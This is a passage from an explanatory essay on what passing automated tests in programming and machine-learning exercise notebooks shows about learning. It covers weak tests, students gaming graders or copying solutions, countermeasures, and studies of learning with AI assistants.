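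| Token | Scores for tokens 1, 2, 3 | Weights without the mask | Weights with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, −8, 6 | 0.73, 0.00, 0.27 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −3, 2, 4 | 0.00, 0.12, 0.88 | 0.01, 0.99, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 6, −2 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.00 |

Without the mask, the second token takes 88% of its information from a token that should be hidden from it. The third row is the same with or without the mask, so a test that compares only the third token's output gives the same result for both versions.

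This holds for a single layer. With two layers, the missing mask changes the first layer's outputs for tokens 1 and 2, and the second layer uses those outputs to compute the last token's values. Comparing the last position's values in a complete GPT-2, which has 12 layers, would therefore expose the error. Comparing only the top prediction might not, if "French" still came first. Training would also reveal the mistake eventually, since a model that has access to the next token learns to copy it.

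Test writers can also test each feature separately. A 2024 transformer assignment from the University of Illinois has four tests of attention: without masks, with a mask for padding (filler tokens that bring texts to the same length), with padding and causal masks together, and with queries and keys from texts of different lengths. Code that ignores its masks passes the first test and should fail the second and third. The fourth makes the table of attention scores rectangular, so code that confuses its rows and columns is likely to produce a shape error.

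### Missing scaling and small weights

A comparison of all the values can still miss an error whose effect is smaller than the tolerance. The missing division by √d is a likely example when the weights are small. GPT-2's weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, and *Building GPT-2 from Scratch* uses the same value. A test writer might reasonably keep that value but shrink the model to a width of 8 and a head size of 4 to make the test faster.

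The size of the effect follows from the rule that a sum of n independent products of two random numbers, with typical sizes a and b, has a typical size of √n · a · b. Each number in a query, key or value is a sum of 8 products of inputs of typical size 1 and weights of typical size 0.02, so its typical size is √8 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.057. A score before scaling is a sum of 4 products of such numbers, so its typical size is √4 × 0.057 × 0.057 = 0.0064. Scaling divides this by √4, which gives 0.0032.

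With or without the scaling, the scores are so close to zero that softmax gives almost equal weights. For the last of five tokens, each weight is about 0.2, and leaving out the scaling changes it by about 0.0006. This changes the weighted average of the values by √5 × 0.0006 × 0.057, or roughly 0.00007. The final matrix multiplies that by √4 × 0.02 = 0.04, leaving a difference of about 0.000003 in the output.

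| Typical size | Weights of 0.02 | Weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a query, key or value | 0.057 | 0.28 |
| Score without scaling | 0.0064 | 0.16 |
| Score with scaling | 0.0032 | 0.08 |
| Difference in an attention weight | 0.0006 | 0.014 |
| Difference in the output | 0.000003 | 0.002 |

The mutant passes because the walkthrough's absolute tolerance of 0.0001 is about 30 times the typical difference. PyTorch's default of 0.00001 for float32 is only about three times the typical difference, so whether the mutant passes would depend on the random draw. The difference grows with the fourth power of the weights because all four matrices contribute a factor. With weights of 0.1, the difference is 625 times as large, and the mutant fails even at a tolerance of 0.0001.

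At GPT-2's real size, weights of 0.02 are large enough for the versions with and without scaling to give clearly different outputs. With a width of 768 and a head size of 64, the attention scores have a typical size of 2.5 without scaling and 0.3 with it. The problem comes from shrinking the model without enlarging the weights.

A typing error can make a test's tolerance so large that wrong code passes. In the University of Illinois' *MP06*, students write a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a bias, and the function that computes its gradients. The notebook compares both with PyTorch's versions using `atol=1e3`, a tolerance of 1,000. The intended value was probably `1e-3`. The numbers in the check are mostly below 10, so a function that returned only zeros in the right shapes would pass. The notebook also prints the largest difference before each comparison, so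 a student who reads the output would notice the problem, but one who only waits for an error would not. According to the notebook, the assignment's tests use a very similar setup. If they use the same tolerance, passing them shows little more than that the outputs have the right shapes.

### Studies of tests in Java courses

*The Influence of Test Suite Properties on Automated Grading of Programming Exercises* (Clegg, McMinn and Fraser, 2020) examines how much a Java program's grade depends on the choice of tests. Its first example is a function that should return the absolute value of a number but returns negative numbers unchanged. The function gets full marks if the only test uses 42, no marks if the only test uses −42, and 50% if both tests are used. Adding a third test raises the grade to 67% if it uses 0 and lowers it to 33% if it uses −10.

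To see whether this happens on a larger scale, Clegg and colleagues took nine Java classes of 53 to 260 lines and generated 3,401 mutants, partly modelled on beginners' mistakes. The tests came from players of Code Defenders, a game that teaches software testing. In each of 30 repetitions, for each class, they drew about 1,000 random sets of 10 to 100 tests and graded every mutant by the percentage of tests it passed.

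The average grade was 96.5%, although every program was a mutant, meaning it contained an error. The same mutant's grade varied between test sets, with an average standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, or 84% of the 3.5 points that the average mutant lost. Grades varied more when the test sets were small. For the smallest class, a simulated lift, the standard deviation was about 9.5 points with 10 tests and 2.6 with 100.

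The average is high partly because each class has many methods, and a test of one method usually can't detect an error in another. A notebook test targets a single function, so it should miss fewer errors. On the other hand, Clegg and colleagues left out mutants that none of the available tests caught, because these might not have been errors, though some may have been real errors that were especially hard to detect.

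They also looked at coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Coverage had the strongest association with grades, and they recommend that tests cover every line of the model solution. But full coverage didn't guarantee that tests caught faults. Some test sets ran every line of a faulty lift program and still gave it 100%. For an attention head, coverage is almost useless as a measure of test quality, because the code has no branches and one call runs every line. Even a shape check with a mutation score of zero has full coverage. Their other main recommendation, to run the tests on real or artificial wrong solutions before using them, applies better here.

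The second study used real student errors. Gu, Rojas and Shin (2025), in *Can Test Generation and Program Repair Inform Automated Assessment of Programming Projects?*, collected 299 submissions for a university assignment to program a coffee machine. Only three were fully correct. For the other 296, they compared the instructor's 60 tests with tests that software generated from the reference solution. The generated tests came from EvoSuite, which searches for tests that run as much of the code as possible, and Qwen2.5, a language model small enough to run on a laptop.

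EvoSuite's tests ran 94% of the reference solution's instructions, compared with 73% for the instructor's, but they found fewer errors. In 150 of the submissions, on average over ten runs, they exposed only some of the faulty methods that the instructor's tests exposed. In another 137, each set found faulty methods that the other missed. Generated tests matched or beat the instructor's in only about 2% of cases. For example, one method checked whether two recipes were equal. EvoSuite compared two empty recipes, while the instructor first added coffee to one and milk to the other. The instructor knew where students were likely to make mistakes. Qwen2.5's tests also fell short of the instructor's in more than half of the submissions, but much stronger models are now available, so this is weak evidence about the tests AI can write today.

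The instructor's tests had gaps too. In 137 submissions, nearly half of the total, the instructor's tests and EvoSuite's tests each exposed at least one faulty method that the other set missed. Gu and colleagues also had Qwen2.5 add 40 tests to the instructor's 60, and the larger set exposed additional faulty methods in 29 submissions.

The two studies show that tests written by experienced instructors can miss real errors, and that tests that run more of the code don't necessarily catch more mistakes. Neither study covered machine-learning notebooks, and the percentages they report don't transfer to tensor code.

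### Variables and results left over in a notebook

All the cells in a notebook run in one session, and a variable stays in memory until the learner deletes it or restarts the session. This can produce misleading results of a kind that is rare in ordinary programs.

nbgrader gives the example of a function `f(x)` that should double an array. An earlier cell has created an array called `arr`, and the student writes `return arr * 2` by mistake. The test `f(arr)` passes. If the test then stores different numbers in `arr` and calls `f(arr)` again, that passes too, because the function reads whatever `arr` contains at that moment. Only an input with a new name and new values exposes the mistake. The guide recommends varying both. Instructors can also delete the variable before the test or use a command that clears the session.

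An attention head can also pass its tests while relying on a variable from another cell. Suppose a demonstration cell creates a mask called `future` for five-token texts, and the learner's function uses that mask instead of creating its own. The function passes every test on five tokens, even a full reference comparison. It breaks when the text length changes, or when someone runs only the function and its test in a new session.

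Test results also depend on the order in which the learner runs the cells. Changing the code in a cell has no effect until the learner runs the cell again, and old output stays on the screen. A learner may pass a test and then break the function while tidying it up, with the success message still showing below the test. The opposite also happens when a learner corrects the function but forgets to run its cell, and the test fails because it still uses the old version. In the University of Illinois' *MP06*, students write their functions in a separate file, which Python would normally load only once per session. The notebook reloads the file before each check so that the check uses the current code.

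Restarting the session and running all the cells from top to bottom removes both problems. Graded courses generally do something like this when they run the submitted notebook. In a course without grades, a success message in a finished notebook may come from an older version of the code or depend on variables that no longer exist.

### Correct code that fails

Tests can also reject correct code, sometimes because of the learner's software. In its 2024 assignment, the University of Illinois compares students' results with outputs that staff generated using PyTorch 2.0.1, and warns that another version may produce "a very small error" that fails the test.

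The test of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input text, is especially sensitive. It adds up the absolute differences between the student's numbers and the saved ones, and passes only if the total rounds to zero at four decimal places. For a text of 10 tokens with 512 numbers each, the sum of 5,120 differences must be below 0.00005. Neighbouring float32 numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so the test can fail if about 420 numbers of that size differ only in the last digit. The online grader avoids the problem by running the reference solution on the same machine as the student's code.

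Differences in convention cause larger mismatches. The same 2024 assignment uses masks in which 1 marks a token to ignore. In the University of Illinois' *MP06*, from 2026, students create a mask in which True marks a token to use. Both conventions work, but a student who followed the 2024 one would get every entry of the 2026 mask wrong. Even swapped axes can be correct, since PyTorch's attention module expects the sequence axis first by default.

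A test can reject correct code if it checks intermediate values instead of the final output. In an attention head, one programmer might replace masked scores with minus infinity and another with −100,000. With ordinary scores, softmax turns both into a weight of zero, so the head's output is the same. A test that compares the scores before softmax would reject one of the two versions.

Correct code can fail a test that fixes the random seed but lets the learner's code create its own weights. The order in which the code draws random numbers then determines which values each matrix gets. If the reference solution creates the query matrix first and the learner creates the key matrix first, the two matrices swap their contents. Both versions are equally good starting points for training, but their outputs differ by far more than any sensible tolerance. Creating the query, key and value matrices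 as one large matrix has a similar effect. Test writers can avoid this by supplying the weights, as the CS336 staff do.

A clear specification of names, shapes and conventions prevents most of these false rejections. The rest mainly weaken the evidence from a fail. In the earlier example with pass rates of 95% and 30%, a fail lowered the probability of understanding from 0.50 to 0.07. Suppose the test wrongly rejects one in six of the programs that would otherwise have passed, regardless of who wrote them. The pass rates fall to 79% and 25%. A pass still raises the probability to 0.76, because both rates fell by the same proportion, but a fail lowers it only to 0.22.

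## Fitting code to the tests

A test can accept wrong code by accident, as a shape check does when the mask is missing. A learner can also work out from the test what code will pass, without solving the problem the test was meant to sample. Such code can pass even a test with a perfect mutation score, because it may look nothing like a mutant of the reference solution.

### Four routes to a pass

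Suppose the exercise is to write softmax, which takes the exponential of each score in a row and divides it by the row's total. A visible test might use one small table of scores:

```python
x = torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [1., 3.]]).log()
assert_close(softmax(x), torch.tensor([[0.50, 0.50], [0.25, 0.75]]))
```

The exponentials of these scores are 1 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 3 in the second, which gives the expected weights.

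A learner can pass by storing the answer. The function ignores its input and returns the table from the test:

```python
def softmax(x):
    return torch.tensor([[0.50, 0.50], [0.25, 0.75]])
```

A learner can just as easily call code that already solves the exercise. PyTorch has a built-in softmax, `x.softmax(dim=-1)`, and if the reference solution is on the same computer, the learner's function can import it and return its output.

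The learner can also alter the test. Putting a `#` in front of the `assert` line turns it into a comment, and the cell then runs without an error. In *The Exercises*, part of a JavaScript course, every test is off until the learner deletes the word "skip", so a learner who leaves the word in place never sees a failure.

Finally, a learner can pass a test by trial and error. Suppose they write `x.exp() / x.exp().sum(dim=0)`, which fails. Changing `dim` to 1 still fails, but then adding `keepdim=True` passes, because the totals form a column and PyTorch divides each row by its own total. The two settings have two values each, so there are four versions to try, and only one passes. A learner could find it in a minute without knowing what either setting does.

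Stored answers and altered tests undermine the first premise, that the code is correct. Calling a finished solution returns correct values, but the learner hasn't written the calculation. When a learner writes correct code by trial and error, only the third premise is in doubt, that writing it required understanding.

### Which measures stop which route

| Measure | Stored answers | Calling a finished solution | Altering the test | Trial and error |
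|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random inputs on every run | stops it | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Hidden tests run by the grader | stops it if the inputs are new | no effect | stops it | slows it if results are late or attempts limited |
| Learner's code in a separate process | no effect | stops calls to the reference solution | stops it | no effect |
| Limits on library functions | no effect | stops calls to those functions | no effect | no effect |
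| Limit on submissions | no effect | no effect | no effect | slows it |

Random inputs help prevent students from hard-coding answers, because students can't list the outputs in advance. If the test always uses the same random seed, it generates the same inputs every time and loses this protection. *Beyond Simple Input-Output Assessment Tasks* (Jordao, 2026) describes machine-learning exercises at the University of São Paulo in which the seed is one of the inputs, so a single number in each test case can produce a large matrix of new data.

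Some students try to store answers even when the test inputs are random. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (Challen and Nordick, 2025) presents Questioner, a system for Java and Kotlin that compares each submission with the reference solution on random inputs. Challen and Nordick have seen students list test cases in a long chain of if-else statements. Questioner therefore counts the paths through each submission and rejects any that exceed a limit. The limit is far higher than the reference solution needs but far lower than the number of test inputs, so a submission that listed every input would exceed it.

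When a test compares a student's output with a reference solution's, the student can pass by calling the reference solution, even if the inputs are random, because the test then compares the solution with itself. Kratzke (2019), in *Smart Like a Fox*, found first-year Java students doing this. When a student misspelt a method name, the error message quoted a line of the grader's code that included the name of the reference method, which the student could then call. Kratzke recommends running the student's code and the grader in separate processes.

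Malone, Wang and Monrose (2023) built such a system for a university security course and describe it in *Securely Autograding Cybersecurity Exercises Using Web Accessible Jupyter Notebooks*. Their server cuts each notebook into small scripts, and the grader only sends input to a script and reads its output. Library functions still work, because they belong to the learner's own programming environment.

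Courses restrict which library functions students can use. UT Austin tells students to build a transformer without PyTorch's ready-made self-attention layers. Questioner enforces restrictions automatically by allowing only the library classes that the reference solution uses, plus any the instructor adds. Whether a library function is a shortcut depends on the exercise, though. When an exercise involves principal component analysis, a method for summarising data with fewer variables, Jordao may tell students exactly which NumPy function to call, since different valid methods can give incompatible outputs.

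Checking source code for particular words is unreliable. *On the Nature of Programming Exercises* (2020) points out that a student who knows the grader looks for a keyword can write it in a comment. Jordao has a language model read the exercise and the submission and give a score from 0 to 10, so the instructor knows which submissions to inspect. The model can still miss violations.

### Gaming and tinkering

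In research on tutoring software, "gaming the system" means getting through exercises by exploiting how the software responds instead of thinking about the material. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes gaming, which uses loopholes in the rules, from cheating, which breaks them.

Storing an answer in a function is always deliberate, but trial and error is harder to classify. A learner who changes `dim` from 0 to 1, prints the result and works out what happened is tinkering, which is a normal way to learn PyTorch. Another learner just tries settings until the test passes. Their finished notebooks are identical, and the same person may work both ways in one evening. Kevin Lin of the University of Washington, quoted by Turnitin, calls the second habit "autograder-driven development", in which students make small changes, seemingly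 at random, and resubmit until every test passes.

Baker and colleagues studied 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 who used a mathematics tutoring program for two lessons on scatterplots. Observers watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, 563 times. They counted a pupil as gaming the program if the pupil rushed through the hints or entered answers systematically, for example 1, 2, 3, 4, until the program accepted one. They saw 24% of the pupils do this at least once, although it took up 3% of the time.

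Pupils who gamed the system more scored lower on the test afterwards (r = −0.38). Chatting about other things took up 11% of the time, but its correlation with the score was weaker and not statistically significant (r = −0.19). Lost time alone therefore doesn't explain the lower scores well.

The eight pupils who gamed most averaged 44% on the final test, against 78% for those whom the observers never saw gaming. But the eight had also known much less at the start. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with 24 pupils who started equally low but didn't game. Those pupils averaged 68%. The 24-point gap is large, but with only eight pupils in one group it could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Observers checked each pupil about eight times, so one or two sightings decided who counted as a frequent gamer. The pupils who gamed may also have done so partly because they were the most lost.

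Estimates of how common gaming is depend on the software and the way of counting. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008), in *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, report that 10% to 40% of students gamed the systems studied. LearnLab's *Help abuse* cites a geometry unit in which students misused the hints in 36% of their actions, or 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one. Baker's later retrospective, *Gaming the System*, reports that differences between lessons predicted a considerable part of the variation in gaming, so exercise writers may have some influence over it. For example, a notebook that leaves only a `dim` argument to fill in makes guessing very easy.

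### Resubmissions and stored answers in course records

*Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (Zhang, Burte and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 199 students in an introductory Python course at five American community colleges. The students submitted an average of 66 times over five projects, or three to four times per task if they attempted every task. The standard deviation was 72, so some students submitted far more often than the average.

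The students never opened 28% of the feedback pages. After a submission with less than full marks, the next score was higher in 38% of cases if the student had opened the feedback and in 34% if not. Most resubmissions brought no improvement, and opening the feedback made only a small difference. The students may have been guessing, but they may also have been thinking hard about a difficult problem, or have spotted their own mistake before the feedback arrived.

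Long programs take many more attempts than short ones. In a course on the programming language Prolog, described in *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026), only 440 of 5,280 submissions for the main project (about 8%) were correct, compared with 69% for the short practice exercises. Even a small problem can take many tries. *Enhancing Programming Error Messages in Real Time with Generative AI* (2024) reports that 42 students assigned a prime factorisation program made an average of 6.4 submissions each, with a maximum of 24.

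*Analyzing the Quality of Submissions in Online Programming Courses* (2023) describes a student who made 47 attempts at a task about buying school desks, the longest Python series in the study. The student's code already passed the tests, and many of the further attempts were to clear formatting warnings. Some students in the study tried every possible option until a warning disappeared, and some broke correct code while doing so.

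Direct counts of stored answers are rare. Kratzke examined 570 of the 3,344 submissions from two Java courses with about 190 students. He found 66 with stored answers, 6 that called the reference solution, and 2 that printed a line the grading software would read as full marks. Another 31 avoided the required technique, for instance with a function that looked recursive but used an ordinary loop. Kratzke warns against treating these figures as rates, because he looked for suspicious submissions, such as those with unusually many conditions. Still, at least 66 of all the submissions, or about 2%, contained stored answers at some point, in courses where students could see the test inputs.

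These records show that repeated submission is normal among people learning to program, and that a small number of beginners store answers when they can. None of the records comes from an alignment course.

### Penalties for lower scores

Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*, tried to discourage careless resubmission with a grade penalty. Students in a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia worked in pairs on a program of about 1,000 lines, which the instructors graded with 42 unit tests. In autumn 2019, each pair kept its best score. In early 2020, whenever a submission scored lower than the one before, the pair permanently lost half the difference from its final grade, so a fall from 89 to 87 took off one point. The instructors forgave each pair's worst drop.

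| | Autumn 2019, no penalty | Early 2020, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 163 | 137 |
| Average submissions per pair | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Pairs whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Mean grade | 92% | 82% |

Students became more careful. Of the 241 who answered a survey, 163 reported more caution and 83 said they did more testing of their own. It is less certain that submissions halved, because the autumn figure includes every upload, even those made only to share code with a partner. The instructors also made other changes, such as removing a 12-hour wait between grade requests and adding basic tests that students could run freely.

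The mean grade fell by ten points while the median barely moved, so a minority of pairs did much worse. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that the earlier grades were inflated and that the new ones better reflect comprehension. But the penalty may have kept some pairs from getting feedback they needed. One pair waited so long to submit that it missed the deadline, and twelve others stopped at 90% to 95% because they didn't want to risk a penalty. It would take a separate test of understanding to tell which explanation is right.

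The penalty also depends only on the total score, so a submission that breaks one test and fixes another of equal weight incurs no penalty. A pair could therefore still go back and forth between two faults.

### What the other measures cost an honest learner

A limit on submissions makes a pass more informative. In the earlier example with pass rates of 95% and 30%, a pass within three attempts raises the probability of understanding from 0.50 to 0.60, and a pass within two raises it to 0.66. With a limit of two attempts, only one in 400 students who understand would fail both.

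That last figure is too optimistic because it treats attempts as independent. If a test rejects correct code over a convention about masks, it will reject the same code again, and the learner will use up the attempts on a problem unrelated to understanding. PrairieLearn, an online assessment platform, separates the two purposes of a test by allowing unlimited attempts on homework and limiting them on exams, where later attempts can earn fewer points. A limit also needs a grader that counts attempts, so it can't apply to public tests like those of ARENA and CS336.

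Delaying feedback slows down guessing without capping the number of submissions. In *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects*, Leinonen, Denny and Whalley (2022) compared two years of a C programming course. In 2019, 952 students could get automated feedback on two fixed dates before the final deadline. In 2020, 918 students got it immediately, but each submission of a task from the third onwards carried a 10% mark penalty. Average project marks were almost the same, at 87% in 2019 and 89% in 2020. More students agreed that they had received helpful feedback in the year with fixed dates (88% against 72%). However, the projects differed between the two years, and the pandemic disrupted the second.

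Fixed feedback dates disadvantage students who start late. Among the 85 students in 2019 who had failed the first half of the course, those who submitted in time for the first feedback date averaged 73% on the project. Those who submitted only at the end, too late to use any feedback, averaged 40%. The early submitters may simply have been better organised. Waiting days for feedback would be even worse in a notebook, where each function often depends on the one before.

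Hidden tests and brief error messages give all students less information. *Computing with CodeRunner at Coventry University* (2019) calls hidden tests essential to stop students from writing a large if-statement with all the known inputs. Some of Jordao's students complained that the messages for failed tests weren't informative enough, but he notes that printing the expected output could make an exercise trivial.

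Malone and colleagues have found a reasonable compromise. Their students get local checks that explain what went wrong, and a separate grader that reports little more than which tasks succeeded. The local checks cover only some of the graded cases, so students can't pass by hard-coding the answers to them. Honest students lose very little, and most of the extra work falls on the instructor, who has to write and maintain both sets of tests.

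### Courses without grades

In an ungraded course like ARENA, a stored answer gets the learner only a success message. *The Exercises* says the only way to cheat is to "cheat yourself out of learning".

There is some evidence that most students don't take a shortcut just because it is available. EdSurge's *Online Students are (Mostly) Honest Students, New Study Finds* (2016) reports that of 533 programming students who could freely view the answers to their homework, about 1% looked before trying. *Usage of Hints on Coding-Based Summative Assessments* describes an exam in which students could reveal an answer and still get 20% of the points for copying it into the right place, but some preferred to take zero.

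Still, people also game systems for reasons other than marks. Baker and colleagues describe pupils using hints and guesses to get to the next problem, and an ARENA learner who is behind schedule has the same reason to hurry. That learner has little need to store answers or alter tests, because the solutions are available. McDougall assumes in *How ARENA course material gets made* that students will look at them.

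Trial and error is the route most likely to matter at ARENA, because it requires no intention to deceive. The learner sees the same success message as someone who worked the problem out, and may move on without noticing that anything is missing. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* suggests that learners who are stuck on important material instead identify what they are missing, take only that from the solution, and go back to the problem. In the softmax exercise, the missing piece would be what `keepdim=True` does to the shape of the totals. A learner who looks that up can use it in the next function, while one who found the setting by chance will probably have to guess again.

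## Copying published solutions and having AI write the answer

A learner who is stuck on an ARENA exercise can open the solution below it, copy the code into the notebook and run the test. The test passes because the code is correct, even though the learner didn't write it. Random inputs, hidden tests and tighter tolerances can't detect the copying because they only check whether the code is correct. AI systems can also write code for learners to copy when an exercise has no published solution.

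### Why alignment courses publish their solutions

ARENA explains that many talented people want to do technical AI safety research and that the field needs scalable ways to train them. A bootcamp with about 30 places can't meet that need alone, so ARENA lets anyone work through the material at their own pace. People who study alone have no teaching assistant, and published solutions partly fill that role. They help learners who are stuck, and they show learners whose code already passes how a more experienced programmer would have written it. ARENA doesn't grade the exercises, so hiding the solutions would hurt these learners without protecting the integrity of any grades.

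ARENA could hardly withdraw the solutions now in any case. Kaieda reports that its repository had 777 forks, or personal copies, in August 2026.

Solutions are also easy to find. On ARENA's website, the solution is in a box directly under the empty function and opens with one click. Some exercise sets come as two notebooks, one with gaps to fill in and one with the finished code, its output and a commentary. In *Create a Transformer From Scratch*, Warner (2025) keeps reference solutions in separate folders and urges learners to try each exercise first because "the learning happens in the struggle".

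Universities that grade similar work can keep their own solutions private, but they can't stop former students from posting theirs. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has many completed assignments from large courses, such as Stanford's CS231n on image recognition and Andrew Ng's deep learning courses on Coursera. A learner rebuilding GPT-2 doesn't need a course's solution, since many programmers have published their own versions of the model.

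### Similarity detection and short functions

Universities often look for copied code by comparing submissions. MOSS, a free tool that many programming courses use, breaks each program into short overlapping pieces, converts a selection of them into numbers, and counts how many numbers two programs share. It ignores variable names and spacing, so changing those doesn't hide a copy.

In *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI*, Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2024) measure the distance between each pair of submissions. Their program first gives the variables in every submission the same standard names. It then counts how many characters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one submission into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one. A distance of 0 means the two are identical after this renaming.

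Suppose two learners write softmax independently:

```python
def softmax(x):
    e = x.exp()
    return e / e.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)

def softmax(scores):
    weights = scores.exp()
    return weights / weights.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
```

Once the names are standardized, the two functions are identical, so their distance is 0. If a third learner writes `dim=1` instead of `dim=-1`, the distance is one character in 79, or about 0.01. None of the three learners copied anything. Their functions are similar because the notebook supplied the function's name and input, and the formula determined nearly everything else.

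Two students writing a program of several hundred lines are unlikely to make all the same small decisions by chance. But when a function has one natural answer, students working honestly can be expected to write matching code. MOSS also ignores passages that appear in many submissions, since these usually come from the course's template. In a notebook exercise, this would exclude most of the answer from the comparison.

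Chen and colleagues therefore looked for code that was unusually far from the rest of the class. They had noticed students in an introductory Python course who read a question and produced a seven-line program in 17 seconds. They found four signs of copying in the outlying submissions: syntax that the course hadn't taught, comments, unnecessary print statements, and leftover code for trying out the function. They estimate that these signs miss about 15% of copied answers and that about 10% of the answers they flag are honest. The method relies on a class of beginners who all know the same small part of Python. Participants who got into ARENA through a coding test can be expected to write comments and use advanced syntax in their own code.

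In *Argus*, Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) compared MOSS, which checks for similar code, with their own program, also called Argus, in a C programming course at Purdue University. In spring 2026, MOSS found only two or three suspicious pairs of students per assignment. Argus searches the saved history of each student's work for signs of AI use. After reviewing its results by hand, the staff flagged 267 of 584 students (46%) for at least one assignment. The course's tests were hidden, but an AI system that writes correct code can pass tests it hasn't seen.

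Argus checks for several signs, one of which is a burst of at least 30 new lines at 15 or more per minute, so pasting a five-line function would never trigger this check. A finished notebook also normally contains no history of how its code came about.

### Reading, rebuilding and pasting

Looking at a solution can be a good way to learn. In experiments that John Sweller and Graham Cooper published in 1985, some pupils studied worked examples in algebra (problems with the solution steps written out) and solved similar problems, while others solved all the problems themselves. Those who studied examples needed less time, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. They were no faster or more accurate on problems with a different structure.

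The usual explanation is that working memory is limited, so a beginner who has to search for a solution has little capacity left for noticing why it works. Later research found that the advantage of studying solutions shrinks as learners gain experience and can reverse. By that logic, someone new to attention layers has more to gain from reading the solution than someone who has already built one. How people read also matters. Michelene Chi and colleagues found in 1989 that the physics students who learned most from examples were those who explained the steps to themselves.

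Rebuilding the function after closing the solution also gives the learner practice at recall. Chen and colleagues summarise a large body of research showing that people learn by recalling things from memory, especially if they space out their practice and get feedback. A notebook's test provides the feedback. *ARENA in 12 weeks*, a plan for study groups without teaching assistants, has a rule that a learner who is stuck may always open the solutions notebook but should then derive the answer again.

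A learner can paste a function without being able to explain or recall it, though they can still study it afterwards. They can also rebuild a function without understanding it, by remembering five lines for a minute. Waiting a day before rebuilding makes this less likely, and so does changing the task slightly, for example by taking the queries from one text and the keys from another.

Students who copy a lot tend to do worse in exams. Chen and colleagues studied 983 students over two semesters and found that a 25% increase in the share of programming answers with signs of copying predicted a final exam score about 10% lower. They also cite Palazzo and colleagues' analysis of 428 MIT students in a physics course with online homework. Its model predicted that a student who copied every answer would score 2.42 standard deviations lower on the exam's analytical problems than one who copied none.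 Both results are correlations, and students who are already struggling have more reason to copy. Neither result distinguishes students who studied what they copied from those who didn't.

A learner who worked out the function, one who read the solution and rebuilt it, and one who pasted it can all hand in identical notebooks.

### AI and the unsupervised pass

Learners can copy an answer from an AI system even when no solution exists online, and an editor with AI autocompletion suggests the answer before they ask. These systems are well suited to writing the functions in exercise notebooks because those functions are short, precisely specified and similar to a lot of published code. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) note in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* that many current models get near-perfect scores on established coding benchmarks.

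In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) measured how access to ChatGPT affected unit-test scores. They gave 55 computer science students at UNSW Sydney three C programs, each with a function to fill in. The students were taking their first programming course or had recently taken it. Those who could use ChatGPT got 89% of the points on automated unit tests, compared with 69% for those who could search the web but not use AI.

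*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) argues that once everyone has a tool that can produce the graded work, the mark no longer shows that the student did the work. In a notebook, learners who don't understand a function can now pass its tests about as often as learners who do, so the likelihood ratio of an unsupervised pass is close to 1.

The pass on the first attempt loses the most value, because an AI system often needs only one try.

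Even before AI, a pass reached after repeated attempts was weaker evidence of understanding. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) compares several years of a course and finds no significant change in assignment scores, which were high and varied little even before AI arrived. Students could resubmit until every test passed, and they could already get help from teaching assistants, classmates and the internet.

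### Developers learning a new library

Passing the tests with AI could still be a sign of learning if the learner understood the code along the way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment at Anthropic. The 52 participants were developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and retrieving records and handling missing ones. The instructions explained the necessary concepts, much as an exercise notebook does.

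Half of the participants had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions to both tasks. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, but not writing code.

All 26 people with the assistant finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. On the quiz, the group with the assistant averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010), a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Shen and Tamkin report the difference as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to it.

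Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
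| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Everyone in the table finished the tasks, but the average quiz scores range from 24% to 86%. Two people asked follow-up questions about the code the assistant gave them, but otherwise did nearly the same thing as the four who had it write everything. The difference between the two groups resembles the difference between studying a solution and pasting it.

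The table is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two halves of the experiment. Its groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. The experiment also covers only one session, with a quiz straight afterwards. Still, its participants resemble ARENA's learners more than first-year students do, because they already knew Python and were learning an unfamiliar library.

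### Other experiments on AI and learning

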